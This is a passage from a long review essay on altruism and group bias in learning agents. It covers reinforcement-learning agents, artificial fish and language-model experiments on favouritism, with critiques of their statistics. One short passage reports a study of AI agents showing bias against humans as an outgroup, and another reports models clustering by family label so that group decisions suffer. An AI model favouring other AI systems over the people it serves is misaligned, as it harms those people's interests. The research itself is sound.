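Low energy adds about 2.9 to an agent's hunger. If the possessor has high energy and its partner is hungry, passing food lowers the coupled hunger by half that amount, or about 1.5. The possessor's 10% risk of becoming hungry adds only about 0.3. If only the next step is counted, passing is worthwhile whenever the weight on the partner's hunger is above 0.1.

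The coupled agents learned to share food, which kept both fed. Those that couldn't see their partner's state passed food often, to be safe, while those that could passed it mainly when the partner needed it.

In another experiment, agents had to infer a partner's hunger from its expressions. They learned how hunger produced their own expressions and used this to read the partner's. In a game where the agent with the food had to carry it along a corridor, episodes lasted about 350 steps when its reward did not depend on the partner's hunger, and between 2,100 and 2,800 steps when it did. The agents had therefore learned to recognise another's need, but they acted on it only because the designers had made that need part of their reward.

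In *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, Sanyal (2026) reproduced the effect in a simpler agent with hand-written rules instead of learned ones. The agent has one item of food. If it eats the food, it ends with 0.79 energy and its partner with 0.19. If it passes the food, it ends with 0.54 and its partner with 0.44. It passes the food only when the coupling is stronger than about 0.91, and Sanyal set it to 0.95. When he removed the coupling or gave the agent false information about its partner, the agent went back to eating.

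Sanyal argues that this differs from an ordinary social reward because the agent evaluates only its own predicted state and has no separate goal of helping. This may matter for biology, since an animal could inherit a tendency to feel others' distress without inheriting a rule to help. But both models have the connection built in, at a strength their designers chose. Sanyal says his result isn't a claim about altruism.

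### Which results count as altruism?

| Agents | Source of the giving | Return to the giver | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks trained on games without conflict | Habit from earlier games | None in the test | Costly learned habit, probably temporary |
| Robots that evolved in groups of relatives | Selection | None for the act itself | Altruism, but evolved |
| Agents with a shared, evolved reward network | Group-level selection, then learning | Possibly more apples | Cooperation; altruism untested |
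| Agents trained with uncertain reward sharing | Shared rewards during training | Later cooperation | Reciprocity |
| Prey that a predator pays | The predator's payments | Higher fitness | Paid service |
| Agents coupled to a partner's hunger | The designer's coupling | Relief from the partner's hunger | Costly help from a built-in preference |

The evolved robots are the clearest case of altruism, but they did not learn it. Spiliopoulos's networks come closest to learned altruism, but they learned from corrected answers, and their cooperation may be a mistake that more experience would remove. No agent in these experiments learned from its own reward alone and kept giving after learning that giving reduced that reward.

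## Testing for group bias

An agent that learns from reward tends to drop altruism because every gift reduces its own reward, but group bias may not have that effect. If two partners are equally good, an agent that always picks the one of its own colour earns as much as an agent that picks at random, so the bias can survive once it has formed. It is less obvious why the bias would form.

Researchers have produced group bias in deep reinforcement learning agents by giving them more experience of one colour than another, by making colour a clue to how a partner will behave, and by raising simulated fish with companions of a single colour.

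### Red and blue agents with the same task

Köster and colleagues trained eight red agents and eight blue agents. Each had its own network with random starting weights, saw only the pixels around it, and had a discount factor of 0.99. Eight agents at a time moved around a flat world and picked up three kinds of resource. An agent carrying resources could fire a short-range beam at another agent that was also carrying some, and both then earned a reward proportional to the dot product of their inventories. The dot product is the sum, over the three kinds of resource, of one agent's count times the other's.

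The dot product is 16 if both agents hold four units of resource A, and 0 if one holds four of A and the other holds four of B. Agents therefore earn the most from partners that collect the same resources, and an agent's colour isn't part of the formula.

Each agent split its episodes about equally between two servers. On one, all eight players in an episode had the same colour. On the other, Köster and colleagues mixed the colours at ratios from 8:0 to 4:4. Even at 4:4, an agent therefore had more experience of its own colour. If agents meet at random, the other colour accounts for about 13% of an agent's meetings at 7:1, 21% at 6:2, 27% at 5:3 and 29% at 4:4.

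To measure bias, Köster and colleagues regularly froze copies of the agents and put each copy in a small arena with two immobile agents, one red and one blue, both ready to interact. An unbiased copy would pick the agent of its own colour half the time.

### Contact, colour and walls

Agents of both colours came to prefer their own colour. During training at 6:2, even the two agents in the minority interacted with each other disproportionately often. In the arena, the preference was strongest in agents that had never met the other colour and weaker in those with more contact. In agents with any contact, it declined as training went on, although Köster and colleagues note that unlearning the bias took longer than acquiring it.

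Changing the colours and the layout also changed the bias:

- When Köster and colleagues replaced red and blue with two shades of purple, the bias shrank, and it shrank further when they brought the shades closer together.
- When a wall separated the groups, so that agents could see the other colour but not interact with it, the bias was very strong.
- When they divided the world into eight cells, seven of which had starting points for just one red and one blue agent, most interactions crossed colours and the bias disappeared. The exception was the 8:0 ratio, where the groups never met.

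The result with the cells does not quite fit an explanation based on contact alone. If agents simply preferred the colour they dealt with most, agents in the cells should have favoured the other colour, at least for a while, but Köster and colleagues report no bias. A reversed preference may have been too brief or too small to show up, or something other than the amount of contact may also matter.

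The evidence for these comparisons is weaker than the statistics suggest. Köster and colleagues trained five populations at 6:2 but only one at each of the other ratios. Their test of the effect of contact also treats six agents of each colour as independent observations, even though they trained together. The versions with other colours and layouts used new populations, which makes a fluke less likely, but a few more populations at each ratio would have been more convincing than a very small p-value.

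### How equal rewards can produce a preference

It may seem odd that an agent would prefer one colour when both are equally rewarding. A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose every interaction is worth 1, and an agent keeps an estimate of the value of each colour in a Q-table. Both estimates start at 0, the learning rate is 0.1, and future rewards don't count. After m interactions with a colour, the agent's estimate for it is:

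1 − 0.9ᵐ

At the 6:2 ratio, about 3 in every 14 meetings are with the other colour. The estimates then develop like this:

| Meetings so far | Estimate for own colour | Estimate for other colour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| 28 | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| 70 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.20 |
| 140 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.04 |

The agent learns the value of its own colour first because it has more chances to learn it. The gap is largest after about 22 meetings and takes more than 100 further meetings to almost disappear, so the bias fades more slowly than it forms, as it did in the experiment. The bias would fade even more slowly if the agent acted on its estimates, because it would then avoid the meetings that could correct them.

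A deep network, unlike a Q-table, generalises between partners that look alike, which would explain why the bias was smaller between two shades of purple.

### Did the bias bring an advantage?

Köster and colleagues say they designed the task so that a biased agent would earn no more than an unbiased one. The reward formula ignores colour, but the agents' habits could still make colour matter. For example, red agents playing among themselves might settle on collecting A, while blue agents settle on B. Two red agents with four units each would then earn a reward based on 16, while a red and a blue agent would earn nothing. A red agent would therefore earn more by preferring red partners.

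This could easily happen at 8:0, because nothing there pushes the two groups towards the same resource. It could also happen to some extent at the other ratios, because every agent plays half its episodes only with agents of its own colour.

Köster and colleagues recognised the problem and reran the experiment at every ratio with only one kind of resource in each episode. The groups then can't settle on different resources, so any remaining bias must have another cause. This is the right control, but the article gives the result only in a supplementary figure and doesn't state how much bias remained. The claim that bias brought no advantage therefore depends on that figure.

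A difference in how much the groups collect before they interact, which could arise even with one resource, wouldn't explain the bias. If red agents carried more than blue ones, agents of both colours would earn more from red partners and should prefer them, but in the main experiment each colour preferred its own.

Bias might also save an agent a little time once most other agents are biased, even though the reward formula ignores colour. Köster and colleagues trained some agents only in evenly mixed groups and then placed them among biased agents. The newcomers ended up interacting more with their own colour, because whom an agent meets depends partly on whom the others approach. Agents of its own colour may come to meet it, while it may have to chase agents of the other colour. *Social coordination perpetuates stereotypic expectations and behaviors across generations* (Gelpí, Tang and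 colleagues, 2025) examines a related effect, the persistence of stereotypes from one generation of deep reinforcement learning agents to the next.

### Bias or unfamiliarity?

The strongest preferences appeared in the two situations where they are hardest to interpret. At 8:0, a red agent first sees a blue one in the test arena, after the red agent's network has been frozen, so it may not treat the blue agent as a possible partner. In that case, it approaches red because red is the only thing in the arena it has learned to approach.

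Agents separated by a wall had seen the other colour, but they had correctly learned that moving towards it brought no reward. The arena had no wall, but the copies placed there were frozen, so they couldn't learn that this made a difference.

Agents that had met both colours provide better evidence, because they had earned rewards from the other colour and still preferred their own for a time. This fits the definition of group bias used here, provided that the groups hadn't settled on different resources. But if the Q-table example is a fair guide, the agents preferred their own colour only until they had learned what the other was worth.

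A third colour could help separate bias from unfamiliarity. Researchers could take agents trained at 6:2 and let frozen copies choose between the other colour and a colour they had never seen. If the copies strongly preferred the familiar colour, unfamiliarity would explain much of the 8:0 result.

### Telling individuals apart

People often find it harder to tell members of another group apart, and Köster and colleagues tested their agents for a similar effect. They gave each agent a single identifying pixel and made one agent in each group a worse partner. Agents that interacted with this partner froze for longer than the usual 16 steps, which left them less time to earn rewards. The mixed server used a 7:1 ratio, so agents had little experience of the other colour.

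Agents learned to avoid the slow partner in both groups when the extra delay was long, and in neither group when it was short. At intermediate delays, they recognised the slow partner in their own group but often failed to do so in the other. When the identifying pixel was darker, agents needed a longer delay to learn the difference.

Agents tended to show more bias in runs where they had more trouble identifying the slow partner in the other group than in their own. The correlation was 0.63 with the bright pixel and 0.58 with the dark one, based on 13 runs each. Köster and colleagues rightly count each run once here, but with so few runs the correlations are imprecise. The usual 95% confidence intervals are about 0.12 to 0.88 for the bright pixel and 0.04 to 0.86 for the dark one.

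Köster and colleagues suggest that agents hold one bad partner against the whole group when they can't tell its members apart. This is plausible, but the length of the delay also varied between runs and may have produced the correlation by affecting both recognition and bias. A better test would keep the delay the same and change only how easily agents can identify members of the other group. In *Emergent in-group bias*, Miletitch and Raviv (2026) study sociality and individuation in robot swarms.

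This experiment also weakens the claim that bias brought no advantage. An agent that can identify the slow partner only among its own colour takes a risk whenever it approaches the other colour, so it is reasonable for it to prefer its own.

### Choosing a partner and dividing money

Köster and colleagues compare their results with Tajfel's minimal group experiments, but the two measure different things. The agents choose partners for themselves and expect a reward from the interaction, whereas Tajfel's participants divided money between two other people and gained nothing themselves. An agent could prefer to interact with agents of its own colour without being any more willing to benefit them.

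The agents had also dealt with their own colour much more often before choosing, whereas Tajfel's participants had just joined their groups and didn't know who else was in them. Unequal contact within the experiment therefore can't explain the participants' choices. Language-model agents can show bias in an allocation task like Tajfel's, according to *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (2026), but these models learned from human text.

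Tajfel's task would be difficult to use with agents trained from scratch. An agent that divides rewards between two others and receives nothing itself has no reason to learn one division over another. Researchers could instead train agents to help partners in a game where help is returned and most partners share the agent's colour. They could then stop the agents' learning and test whether the agents give more to strangers of their own colour than to other strangers when nobody can repay them.

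### When colour predicts behaviour

In the red and blue experiment, the designers tried to make colour useless for choosing a good partner. In 1972 the economists Arrow and Phelps described the opposite case, now called statistical discrimination, in which someone who can't observe a person's suitability judges it from a visible trait that has gone along with it in the past. An employer might do this without disliking anyone, because looking at each applicant carefully takes effort.

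*Statistical Discrimination in Learning Agents* (Duéñez-Guzmán, McKee and colleagues, 2021) models group bias with a series of meetings in which each player chooses a partner and then cooperates or defects. Two cooperators get 3 each. A cooperator whose partner defects gets 0, and a defector gets 1 whatever its partner does. A player gains nothing by defecting against a cooperator, so its main problem is finding one.

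They compare four ways of choosing a partner. The table applies their formulas to the case where a partner chosen by colour has a 50% chance of being a cooperator.

| How the player chooses | Total after 2 meetings | Total after 8 meetings |
|---|---|---|
| By colour, and never leaves a partner | 3 | 12 |
| By colour, but leaves a partner that defects | 3.75 | 21 |
| By colour once, then by what it has seen everyone do | 4.5 | 22.5 |
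| Knows in advance who will cooperate | 6 | 24 |

Watching individual partners helps more when there are more meetings in which to use the information, and less when colour is a good guide to behaviour. If a partner chosen by colour has a 90% chance of cooperating, a player that goes only by colour earns 21.6 over eight meetings and one that watches everybody earns 23.7. Watching then adds 2.1, compared with 10.5 in the table. A player therefore has little reason to learn anything else about its partners in a community where colour strongly predicts behaviour.

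Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues turned this model into a boat race for deep reinforcement learning agents. Six players cross a river in two-seat boats to reach apples on the far bank. If both players in a boat paddle, it moves steadily. A player can also flail, which moves the boat only occasionally, and a partner who is paddling then loses half a point. Every player is purple or teal and wears a small badge of four pixels that identifies it for that episode. An episode has two or eight races, so players can learn who paddles and choose a better partner for the next race.

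Each learner trained in a community of 20 frozen agents, ten of each colour. Ten of the agents always cooperated by paddling, and the other ten always flailed. The number of purple cooperators varied across communities, from none to all ten. After training, the learners played 50 episodes with unfamiliar agents whose colour was unrelated to how they rowed.

Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues used two learning algorithms, A3C and the more advanced V-MPO, each with and without an LSTM, a component that lets a network remember earlier steps. They then counted how often each learner shared a boat with each kind of partner and calculated a discrimination index:

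D = |PC − TC| + |PD − TD| − |PC − PD| − |TC − TD|

Here P and T stand for purple and teal, and C and D for cooperators and defectors. Suppose a learner shares a boat with 20 purple cooperators, 20 purple defectors, 5 teal cooperators and 5 teal defectors. Its index is 15 + 15 − 0 − 0 = 30, so it chooses mainly by colour. If it had shared a boat with 20 cooperators and 5 defectors of each colour, its index would be −30. A learner that chooses at random usually scores between −10 and 10.

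| Memory (LSTM) | Races per episode | Index in first race | Index in last race |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 2 | 17.8 | 21.4 |
| No | 8 | 8.7 | 13.2 |
| Yes | 2 | 17.8 | 14.1 |
| Yes | 8 | 6.8 | 4.6 |

Learners with memory discriminated less in the last race than in the first, presumably because they had learned something about the other players. Those without memory discriminated more. Learners trained with eight races also discriminated less than those trained with two. These results are averages, and discrimination varied widely between communities. Learners from the most one-sided communities chose almost entirely by colour, while those from evenly mixed communities had a slightly negative index in the last race.

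Even the learners with memory did much worse than they could have. In eight races they had time to try all five other players, and they could also have watched how the other boats moved. Yet none chose partners by behaviour nearly as consistently as some chose them by colour. This may be partly because a four-pixel badge that changes every episode is much harder to learn from than the colour of a whole figure.

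The index rose roughly in proportion to the bias in the training community. This surprised Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, because a player that maximises its reward should rely on colour as soon as colour is even slightly informative. They suggest that the learners were hedging, since each episode included only five agents from the community and a weak link between colour and behaviour would often not show up in such a small sample.

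The learners showed group bias in the test, where they still chose partners by colour even though colour no longer affected the payoff. As a result, they missed good partners of the other colour. Choosing by colour during training wasn't group bias in the sense used here, because colour did affect the payoff then. The learners were frozen during the test and couldn't adjust, so it shows that the habit carried over to new partners, but not how long it would have lasted.

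The habit also doesn't depend on loyalty to one's own group. If the purple agents in a community perform poorly, a purple learner has good reason to learn to avoid its own colour. Unequal contact, by contrast, makes agents prefer the colour they have met most, which is usually their own.

### Fish raised in matched tanks

The foraging and rowing agents are hard to compare with animals because no animal has grown up under the same conditions. McGraw, Lee and Wood (2024), in *Parallel development of social behavior in biological and artificial fish*, tried to solve this problem with what they call a digital twin experiment. In earlier published experiments, biologists had raised newly hatched zebrafish in controlled tanks. McGraw, Lee and Wood built virtual copies of those tanks in a game engine, raised artificial fish in them, and gave the artificial fish the same tests as the real ones.

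Each artificial fish saw its surroundings through a camera on its head and could swim and turn. Its network started with random weights and learned by a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. McGraw and colleagues built in curiosity as the fish's only source of reward. The fish got no food and no reward for staying near others.

In one version of this reward, a second network predicts what the fish will see next, and the fish gets a larger reward when the prediction is less accurate. Another version rewards views unlike those the fish has seen before. McGraw and colleagues tried four versions and expected each to make the fish follow one another, because the other fish are the hardest thing to predict in a plain white tank.

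The test of group preference copied an experiment by Engeszer, Ryan and Parichy, who raised zebrafish for several months with companions of one of two colour patterns. Given a choice between two shoals, the fish preferred the pattern they had grown up with, whether or not they had it themselves.

McGraw and colleagues raised four orange fish in one virtual cup and four blue fish in another. They then stopped the networks from learning and placed each fish between an orange shoal and a blue one. Fish with each of the four kinds of curiosity spent more time near the colour they had grown up with. When all eight swam together, they separated by colour.

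The artificial fish preferred the familiar group more strongly than the real fish did. Real fish spent about 62% of their time with it, while most of the artificial fish spent nearly all of their time there. In an earlier version of the experiment, reported by McGraw, Lee and Wood (2023) in *Parallel development of social preferences in fish and machines*, eight artificial fish spent an average of 85.9% of their time with the familiar group. Five were above 90% and three were between 55% and 63%. The paper gives a p-value below 0.00001 for all eight together, but the reported t of 5.27 corresponds to about 0.001, and even that assumes that fish raised in the same cup are independent.

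McGraw and colleagues suggest that the real fish had a weaker preference because they also had to deal with hunger and other needs. The researchers didn't adjust the artificial fish to match the real ones, so agreement in the direction of the preference counts in favour of the model.

They also removed parts of the set-up to see what the preference depended on:

- Fish raised alone showed little or no preference for either colour, so the preference came from growing up with others.
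- Fish whose curiosity reward was a thousandth of its usual strength generally didn't develop the preference. Since curiosity was the only reward they had, this shows that they needed some reward to learn from. Another reward might have worked as well, and McGraw and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown curiosity to be necessary.

The curious fish preferred what they already knew, apparently because they could no longer learn. A fish that finds the unexpected rewarding should be more interested in strangers of a new colour. But during training, an orange fish earned rewards by following other orange fish, and it kept following them after its network was frozen and the rewards had stopped. McGraw and colleagues compare the freezing to the critical periods of young animals, after which some kinds of learning slow down or end, and they think curiosity needs such a period to produce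 social behaviour.

If the fish had kept learning with both colours present, the preference might have faded or even reversed for a time. The paper doesn't report such a test, which would be a good way to find out how much of the result depends on freezing the fish's learning.

The fish also had no experience of the other colour, so this resembles the 8:0 ratio in the experiment with red and blue agents. They may have ignored the unfamiliar shoal because their networks had never learned to follow anything that looked like it. Raising orange fish among blue ones would show whether a fish's own colour matters. Engeszer and colleagues did a similar test with real fish. Own colour probably doesn't matter here, since these fish seem to have had no way to learn what colour they were.

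The artificial fish were closer to real ones in how they formed groups. McGraw and colleagues compared them with zebrafish studied by Hinz and de Polavieja, who had described the fish's turns with a simple rule. If there are N₁ fish on one side and N₂ on the other, the probability that a fish turns towards the N₁ side is:

p · N₁ / (N₁ + N₂) + (1 − p) / 2

The number p is the share of time a fish spends responding to others. It was 0.01 in real fish at six days old, 0.47 at 24 days and 0.54 in adults. With a p of 0.54, a fish that has two others on its left and one on its right turns left about 59% of the time. In the artificial fish, p also rose during training and ended at least as high as in real adults.

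The match was imperfect: when the other side was empty, real fish turned towards one fish as readily as towards three, but artificial fish responded more strongly to three. The timing is also weaker evidence than it looks, because McGraw and colleagues divided the training into 20 equal parts and compared each with a day of real data. This method can show that behaviours developed in a similar order, but it can't show that they developed at a similar speed.

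In a related abstract, *Imprinting in autonomous artificial agents using deep reinforcement learning*, Lee, Wood and Wood report that agents with the same combination of reinforcement learning and curiosity also imprint on companions they grow up with.

### How the experiments compare

| | Red and blue agents | Boat race | Artificial fish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of reward | Meeting partners with similar resources | Apples | Curiosity |
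| Experience before the test | More contact with own colour | Both colours, but one cooperated more | One colour only |
| What the test measured | Choice between two partners | Partners in each boat | Time near each shoal |
| Cost of the bias in the test | None | Missed good partners | None |
| What reduced the bias | Rewarding contact with the other colour | A less biased community, memory, more races | Growing up alone, very weak curiosity |
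| What else might remove it | Easier recognition of individuals | Further learning where colour doesn't matter | Growing up with both colours, or further learning |

None of these agents had a built-in preference for its own group, and their biases probably have different causes. The red and blue agents seem to have learned about their own colour sooner. The learners in the boat race kept using a rule that had stopped working, and the fish kept following the only colour they had known. More contact would help the red and blue agents, but it wouldn't help a learner in the boat race if the agents it met still behaved differently according to colour.

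Groups can also form because they benefit their members. In *The Emergence of "Us and Them" in 80 Lines of Code*, Gray, Rand and colleagues found that simulated agents with no differences in identity formed groups when they followed rules of reciprocity and transitivity. The agents cooperated within their groups and defected against outsiders, and individual payoffs rose. Baker's agents similarly formed teams after training with uncertain rewards. Favouring a group that benefits its members is strategic behaviour, so it doesn't meet the definition of group bias used here.

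The red and blue experiment could be a stricter test if researchers trained the agents as before and then made interactions with the other colour more rewarding, so that agents would lose reward by choosing their own. In the example with the Q-table, an agent at the 6:2 ratio would still prefer its own colour after 28 meetings even if the other colour had been worth up to 1.9 times as much from the start. This bias would reduce the agent's reward, but it would result from too little experience. Researchers could measure how much reward the agents gave up and how many more meetings they needed before they changed their choice.

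## Language models: agents that learned from human text

The agents in the earlier experiments began with random weights and no human data. Researchers now run many of the same games with language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, partly because they can explain the rules to the models in words. These experiments address a different question, because the models learned from human text beforehand.

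A language model also starts with random weights. In the first stage of training, it repeatedly predicts the next word in a huge collection of human text, and the learning algorithm adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. The text is full of generosity, loyalty to families, teams and nations, and arguments about fairness. It also includes descriptions of dictator games and minimal group experiments. In later stages, people or other models judge the model's answers, and it gets a reward for those they consider helpful.

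Some developers deliberately target social traits in this later training. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, describes changes meant to give a model "a prosocial disposition" that carries over to new situations, in a risk report quoted in the forum post *Genuine question*. Герцен's *Российские ученые изучили культурный код ИИ* reports on a study which found that models take on the cultural values of the people who train them, especially at this stage.

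A generous language model may therefore be copying what people do, copying what people say one should do, or doing what its later training rewarded, and researchers can't tell which from its generosity alone.

Most of these experiments also involve no learning in the sense used so far. The model's weights stay fixed, and the researcher supplies the history of the game in the prompt, the text that the model responds to. That history can affect the model's answers only while it is in the prompt.

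### Eight agents in two arbitrary groups

*Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) adapted Tajfel's minimal group experiment to language models to find out what their favouritism depends on. Each society had eight agents, all run by the same model, in two groups with names such as Blue and Gold. Chen reshuffled the names for every society so that neither carried any meaning.

The societies first played ten rounds. In each round, every agent divided ten points between two others, one from its own group and one from the other. Each agent involved then got a log entry showing who had given how much to whom, and which group each belonged to. After ten rounds, an agent's log held about thirty entries.

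Chen then gave each agent a series of separate decisions, none of which it could remember when making the next. Each was again a division of points between one member of each group, and the conditions came in pairs that differed in a single respect:

- To measure the effect of the label, she compared decisions with and without visible group names, both without any history.
- To measure the effect of history, she compared decisions with and without the log, both with visible group names.

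Favouritism is the number of points an agent gives its own group minus the number it gives the other group. If an agent gives 8 points to its own group and 2 to the other, its favouritism is 6.

The task had two versions. In the costless version, the agent had to give away all ten points, as in Tajfel's experiment. In the costly version, it could keep as many as it liked. Chen tested fifteen OpenAI models this way and repeated the main tests on three Claude models. The table shows four of the eighteen models.

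| Model | Label effect, costless | Label effect, costly | History effect, costless | History effect, costly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-mini | 6.23 | 1.84 | 0.42 | 3.77 |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 9.57 | 2.25 | 0.43 | 7.75 |
| gpt-6-astra | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

When giving was free, gpt-5.6-terra gave nearly everything to its own group based on a name alone. Seeing a history of ten rounds in which each group favoured itself could add almost nothing, because favouritism can't exceed 10. When the model could keep points, the effect of the name fell to 2.25 and the history added 7.75. Together these reach the maximum of 10, so after seeing the history, the model gave essentially all its points to its own group.

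The same pattern held across many models. For all twelve OpenAI models with a label effect above 3 points in the costless task, the effect was about 2 to 7 points smaller in the costly task. The history effect in the costly task was positive for 13 of the 15 models, and it extended to newcomers whom the agent knew only by their group's name.

Three models split the points evenly: gpt-6-astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5. The first did so in 590 of 592 replies.

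### How much does the cost explain?

Chen concludes that earlier studies of language models found a large label effect mostly because the agents gave up nothing by giving points to others. Her result partly reflects how she measures favouritism. She counts it in points, and an agent that keeps some points has fewer to divide, so its favouritism falls even if it divides the rest just as unequally.

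In a set of trials that changed the instructions one phrase at a time, agents that could keep points kept about four, and the label effect fell to about 2.6 points. If these agents had no preference when the labels were hidden, they gave their own group about 4.3 of the six points they gave away, or 72%. When gpt-4.1-mini could not keep points, the label effect was 6.23 points, which means about 81% went to its own group. Measured by share, the label mattered less when agents could keep points, but the drop was much smaller than when measured in points.

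The history effect has the same weakness in reverse. Agents in the sweep kept between 3.4 and 8.7 points without a history, depending on the model, but nearly all the models kept between 0 and 2.8 with one. That left more points to divide unequally, so part of the history effect in points is a change in generosity.

What "costly" means for a language model is also unclear. A human participant takes the money home, and the reward of an agent trained from scratch changes its weights. The points in Chen's task are numbers in a prompt, and the model loses nothing by giving them away, so the task tests whether the model acts as if it had something to lose. Models keep several points when they have no history, which suggests they treat the points as worth having, perhaps because people in their training text would.

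### Histories that reverse the bias

Chen's best evidence comes from an experiment in which she wrote the histories herself. This avoids the problem with counting points, because keeping more or fewer points can't turn a preference for one group into a preference for the other. All the decisions in the next table used the costly task with group labels hidden, though the agents could still recognise the others by their handles. Positive numbers mean the agent favoured its own group.

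| Model | Each group favours itself | Everyone splits evenly | Own group favours the other | Stingy insider, generous outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-mini | 5.97 | 1.15 | −5.04 | 4.31 |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 8.96 | 0.24 | −9.01 | −8.85 |
| gpt-6-astra | 5.61 | 0.02 | −6.72 | −7.51 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.83 | 0.00 | −3.23 | −4.02 |

Agents from all eighteen models, including the three that had split evenly before, favoured the other group after seeing their own group do so. The even splits of gpt-6-astra therefore didn't reflect a fixed commitment to equality. Its copies had opened every game with an even split and kept splitting evenly after seeing only even splits in the log. Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, copied generosity towards the other group but mostly didn't copy favouritism towards its own.

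In the last column, each group generally favoured its own members, but the individual from the agent's own group had been stingy towards the agent and the outsider had been generous. Eleven of the fifteen OpenAI models sided with the generous outsider, while the four smallest still sided with their group. The rowing agents of Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues also had trouble using individual records, although those records were much harder to read than a written log.

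In Chen's experiment, agents stayed biased after the group labels were hidden because they recognised individuals. Researchers could mistake this for group loyalty that had become part of the agent. When Chen also gave the two candidates new handles, so that the agent couldn't connect them with anyone in its log, favouritism dropped to about zero in 14 of the 15 OpenAI models.

Chen calls the mechanism conformity to observed behaviour. The group label extends this conformity to strangers, and an individual's reputation can override it. Much of the data may also fit a simpler description, that the agents are continuing a pattern. Language models learn by continuing text, and a log in which Blue keeps giving to Blue is such a pattern. People who conform often want approval or fear exclusion, but these results can be explained without either motive. One test would be to tell the agents that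 a lottery had made all the allocations in the log. This should weaken the log's influence on agents that were following a norm, but not on agents that were continuing a pattern.

The prompt's wording also affects the results. When Chen rewrote the prompt in plain prose, the history effect in gpt-4.1-mini fell from 3.77 to −0.10. She makes the strong form of her claim only for nine models whose history effect stayed above 2 points under all four wordings.

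She rightly counts each society once in her statistics, but every society of a given model uses the same weights. Repeating the experiment eight times therefore shows how reliably that model behaves, not whether retraining it would have produced different behavior. Comparing models helps somewhat, although fifteen of the eighteen come from one company and all probably learned from much of the same text.

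### When the label is a model's own name

A model's own name might mean something to it, unlike an arbitrary name such as Blue. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, 2026) used the names of the model families that ran the agents, such as Qwen and Gemma, as labels.

Groups of 9 to 25 agents had to agree on a decision by sending messages and voting. In one game they chose a leader, who needed at least three-quarters of the votes. In the other they repeatedly voted on whom to remove. Each group succeeded or failed as a whole, and no agent gained from supporting a member of its own family.

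Del Giudice and colleagues recorded how often an agent adopted the vote that another had just sent it. A program then looked for clusters of agents that often agreed in this way, and a score measured how well these clusters matched the labels, from about 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect match. These are the scores for groups of nine with three agents from each family:

| What the agents saw | Choosing a leader | Removing members |
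|---|---|---|
| No labels | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| True family names | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| Shuffled family names | 0.35 | 0.69 |

When the names were shuffled, agents from different families formed clusters because they had the same label. Using colours instead of family names also split the groups. Across all sizes and mixtures, clusters followed the labels in all 24 experiments with true or shuffled family names and in none of the 12 without labels. The splits hurt performance, as groups with labels needed 30% more rounds on average and their success rate fell from 96% to 81%.

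This fits the definition of group bias used here, since the agents chose whom to follow by a label that had no bearing on the payoff, but it doesn't have to involve loyalty. An agent that must agree with eight others on a leader, and has no information about any of them, needs some basis for choosing, and the label may be the only visible difference between them. If agents in each family settle on one of their own, the group splits even though no agent aimed for a split. Giving the agents another irrelevant difference, such as a number from 1 to 9, would show whether they organise around that as well.

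Two features of these votes may explain why the result also seems at odds with Chen's finding that a label alone has little effect. Agents gave up nothing by supporting their own side, as in one of Chen's tasks. They also played up to 20 or 30 rounds, so a small initial preference could grow as they saw others act on it.

A third kind of label separates AI agents from humans. The January 2026 study *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* tracked bias in interacting agents over time, using payoff tables like Tajfel's, in which no choice reduces the chooser's own payoff. According to Chen, the study also didn't separate the effect of the label from that of the agents' interaction history. An agent's bias against people might therefore come from the word "human", from what it had seen other agents do, or from the many stories in its training text about machines that turn on their makers. Scripted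 histories in which agents treat people well could help separate these causes.

### Ten models as dictators

The dictator game gives a clearer comparison with people. In a 2026 study in the *Journal of the New Economic Association*, researchers from the Higher School of Economics in Perm had ten large language models from the United States, China and Russia divide money with an invented partner. According to Rambler's *Нейросети оказались «альтруистичнее» людей в финансовых вопросах*, the models gave 41% to 68% more than people.

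The models gave between about 39% and 50% of the sum, compared with a usual human average that Rambler puts at 28% to 30%. An even split may reflect a rule about equality more than a wish to benefit the other player. Chen cites two earlier studies in which language models' gifts also clustered around half and changed with the phrasing.

In a second version, the dictator could also take money from the partner. The models did this 29% less often than people, and took less when they did. GPT-4-mini and Qwen were the most generous, while Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok and LLaMA were closest to people.

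The researchers also read the models' explanations, which tended to mention "trust", "fairness" and "equality" for larger gifts, and "rationality" or getting the maximum for oneself for small ones. This doesn't show that an idea of fairness caused the larger gifts, since a model that has chosen an even split will naturally describe it as fair. Asking for the explanation first wouldn't show this either, because the model would then tend to make a choice that fits what it had just written.

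According to ProKazan's *Нейросети оказались щедрее людей в финансовых играх*, Petr Parshakov, who led the project, says the models have no emotions or motivation and only reproduce patterns in their training data. That explains why a model would give at all, but not why it would give more than people do. A model that exactly reproduced how people behave as dictators in the game would give about 28%.

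The difference has two likely causes. People may approve of sharing in writing more than they practise it when their own money is at stake, and later training may push a model towards the answer a considerate assistant would give. Researchers could test this by playing the same game with a model before and after its later training. If the earlier version already gave nearly half, the text would be the main cause of the difference. If it gave about as much as people do and became more generous afterwards, the main cause would be the later training.

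The invented partner complicates the comparison further. The models had no use for the money, and nobody was waiting for a share.

### Regard for other models

*Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) puts language models in situations closer to their ordinary work. It defines welfare regard as a disposition to consider how one's actions might benefit or harm others that may have a welfare, for the others' own sake rather than for their usefulness. The paper calls this a form of altruism, but its definition doesn't require the agent to give anything up.

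They tested Kimi K3, Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 in seven settings, each with one model acting and another on the receiving end. The four main ones were:

- Manager. A reviewer insults a subagent that the model has put in charge of a coding task. The model can comfort the subagent or report the reviewer.
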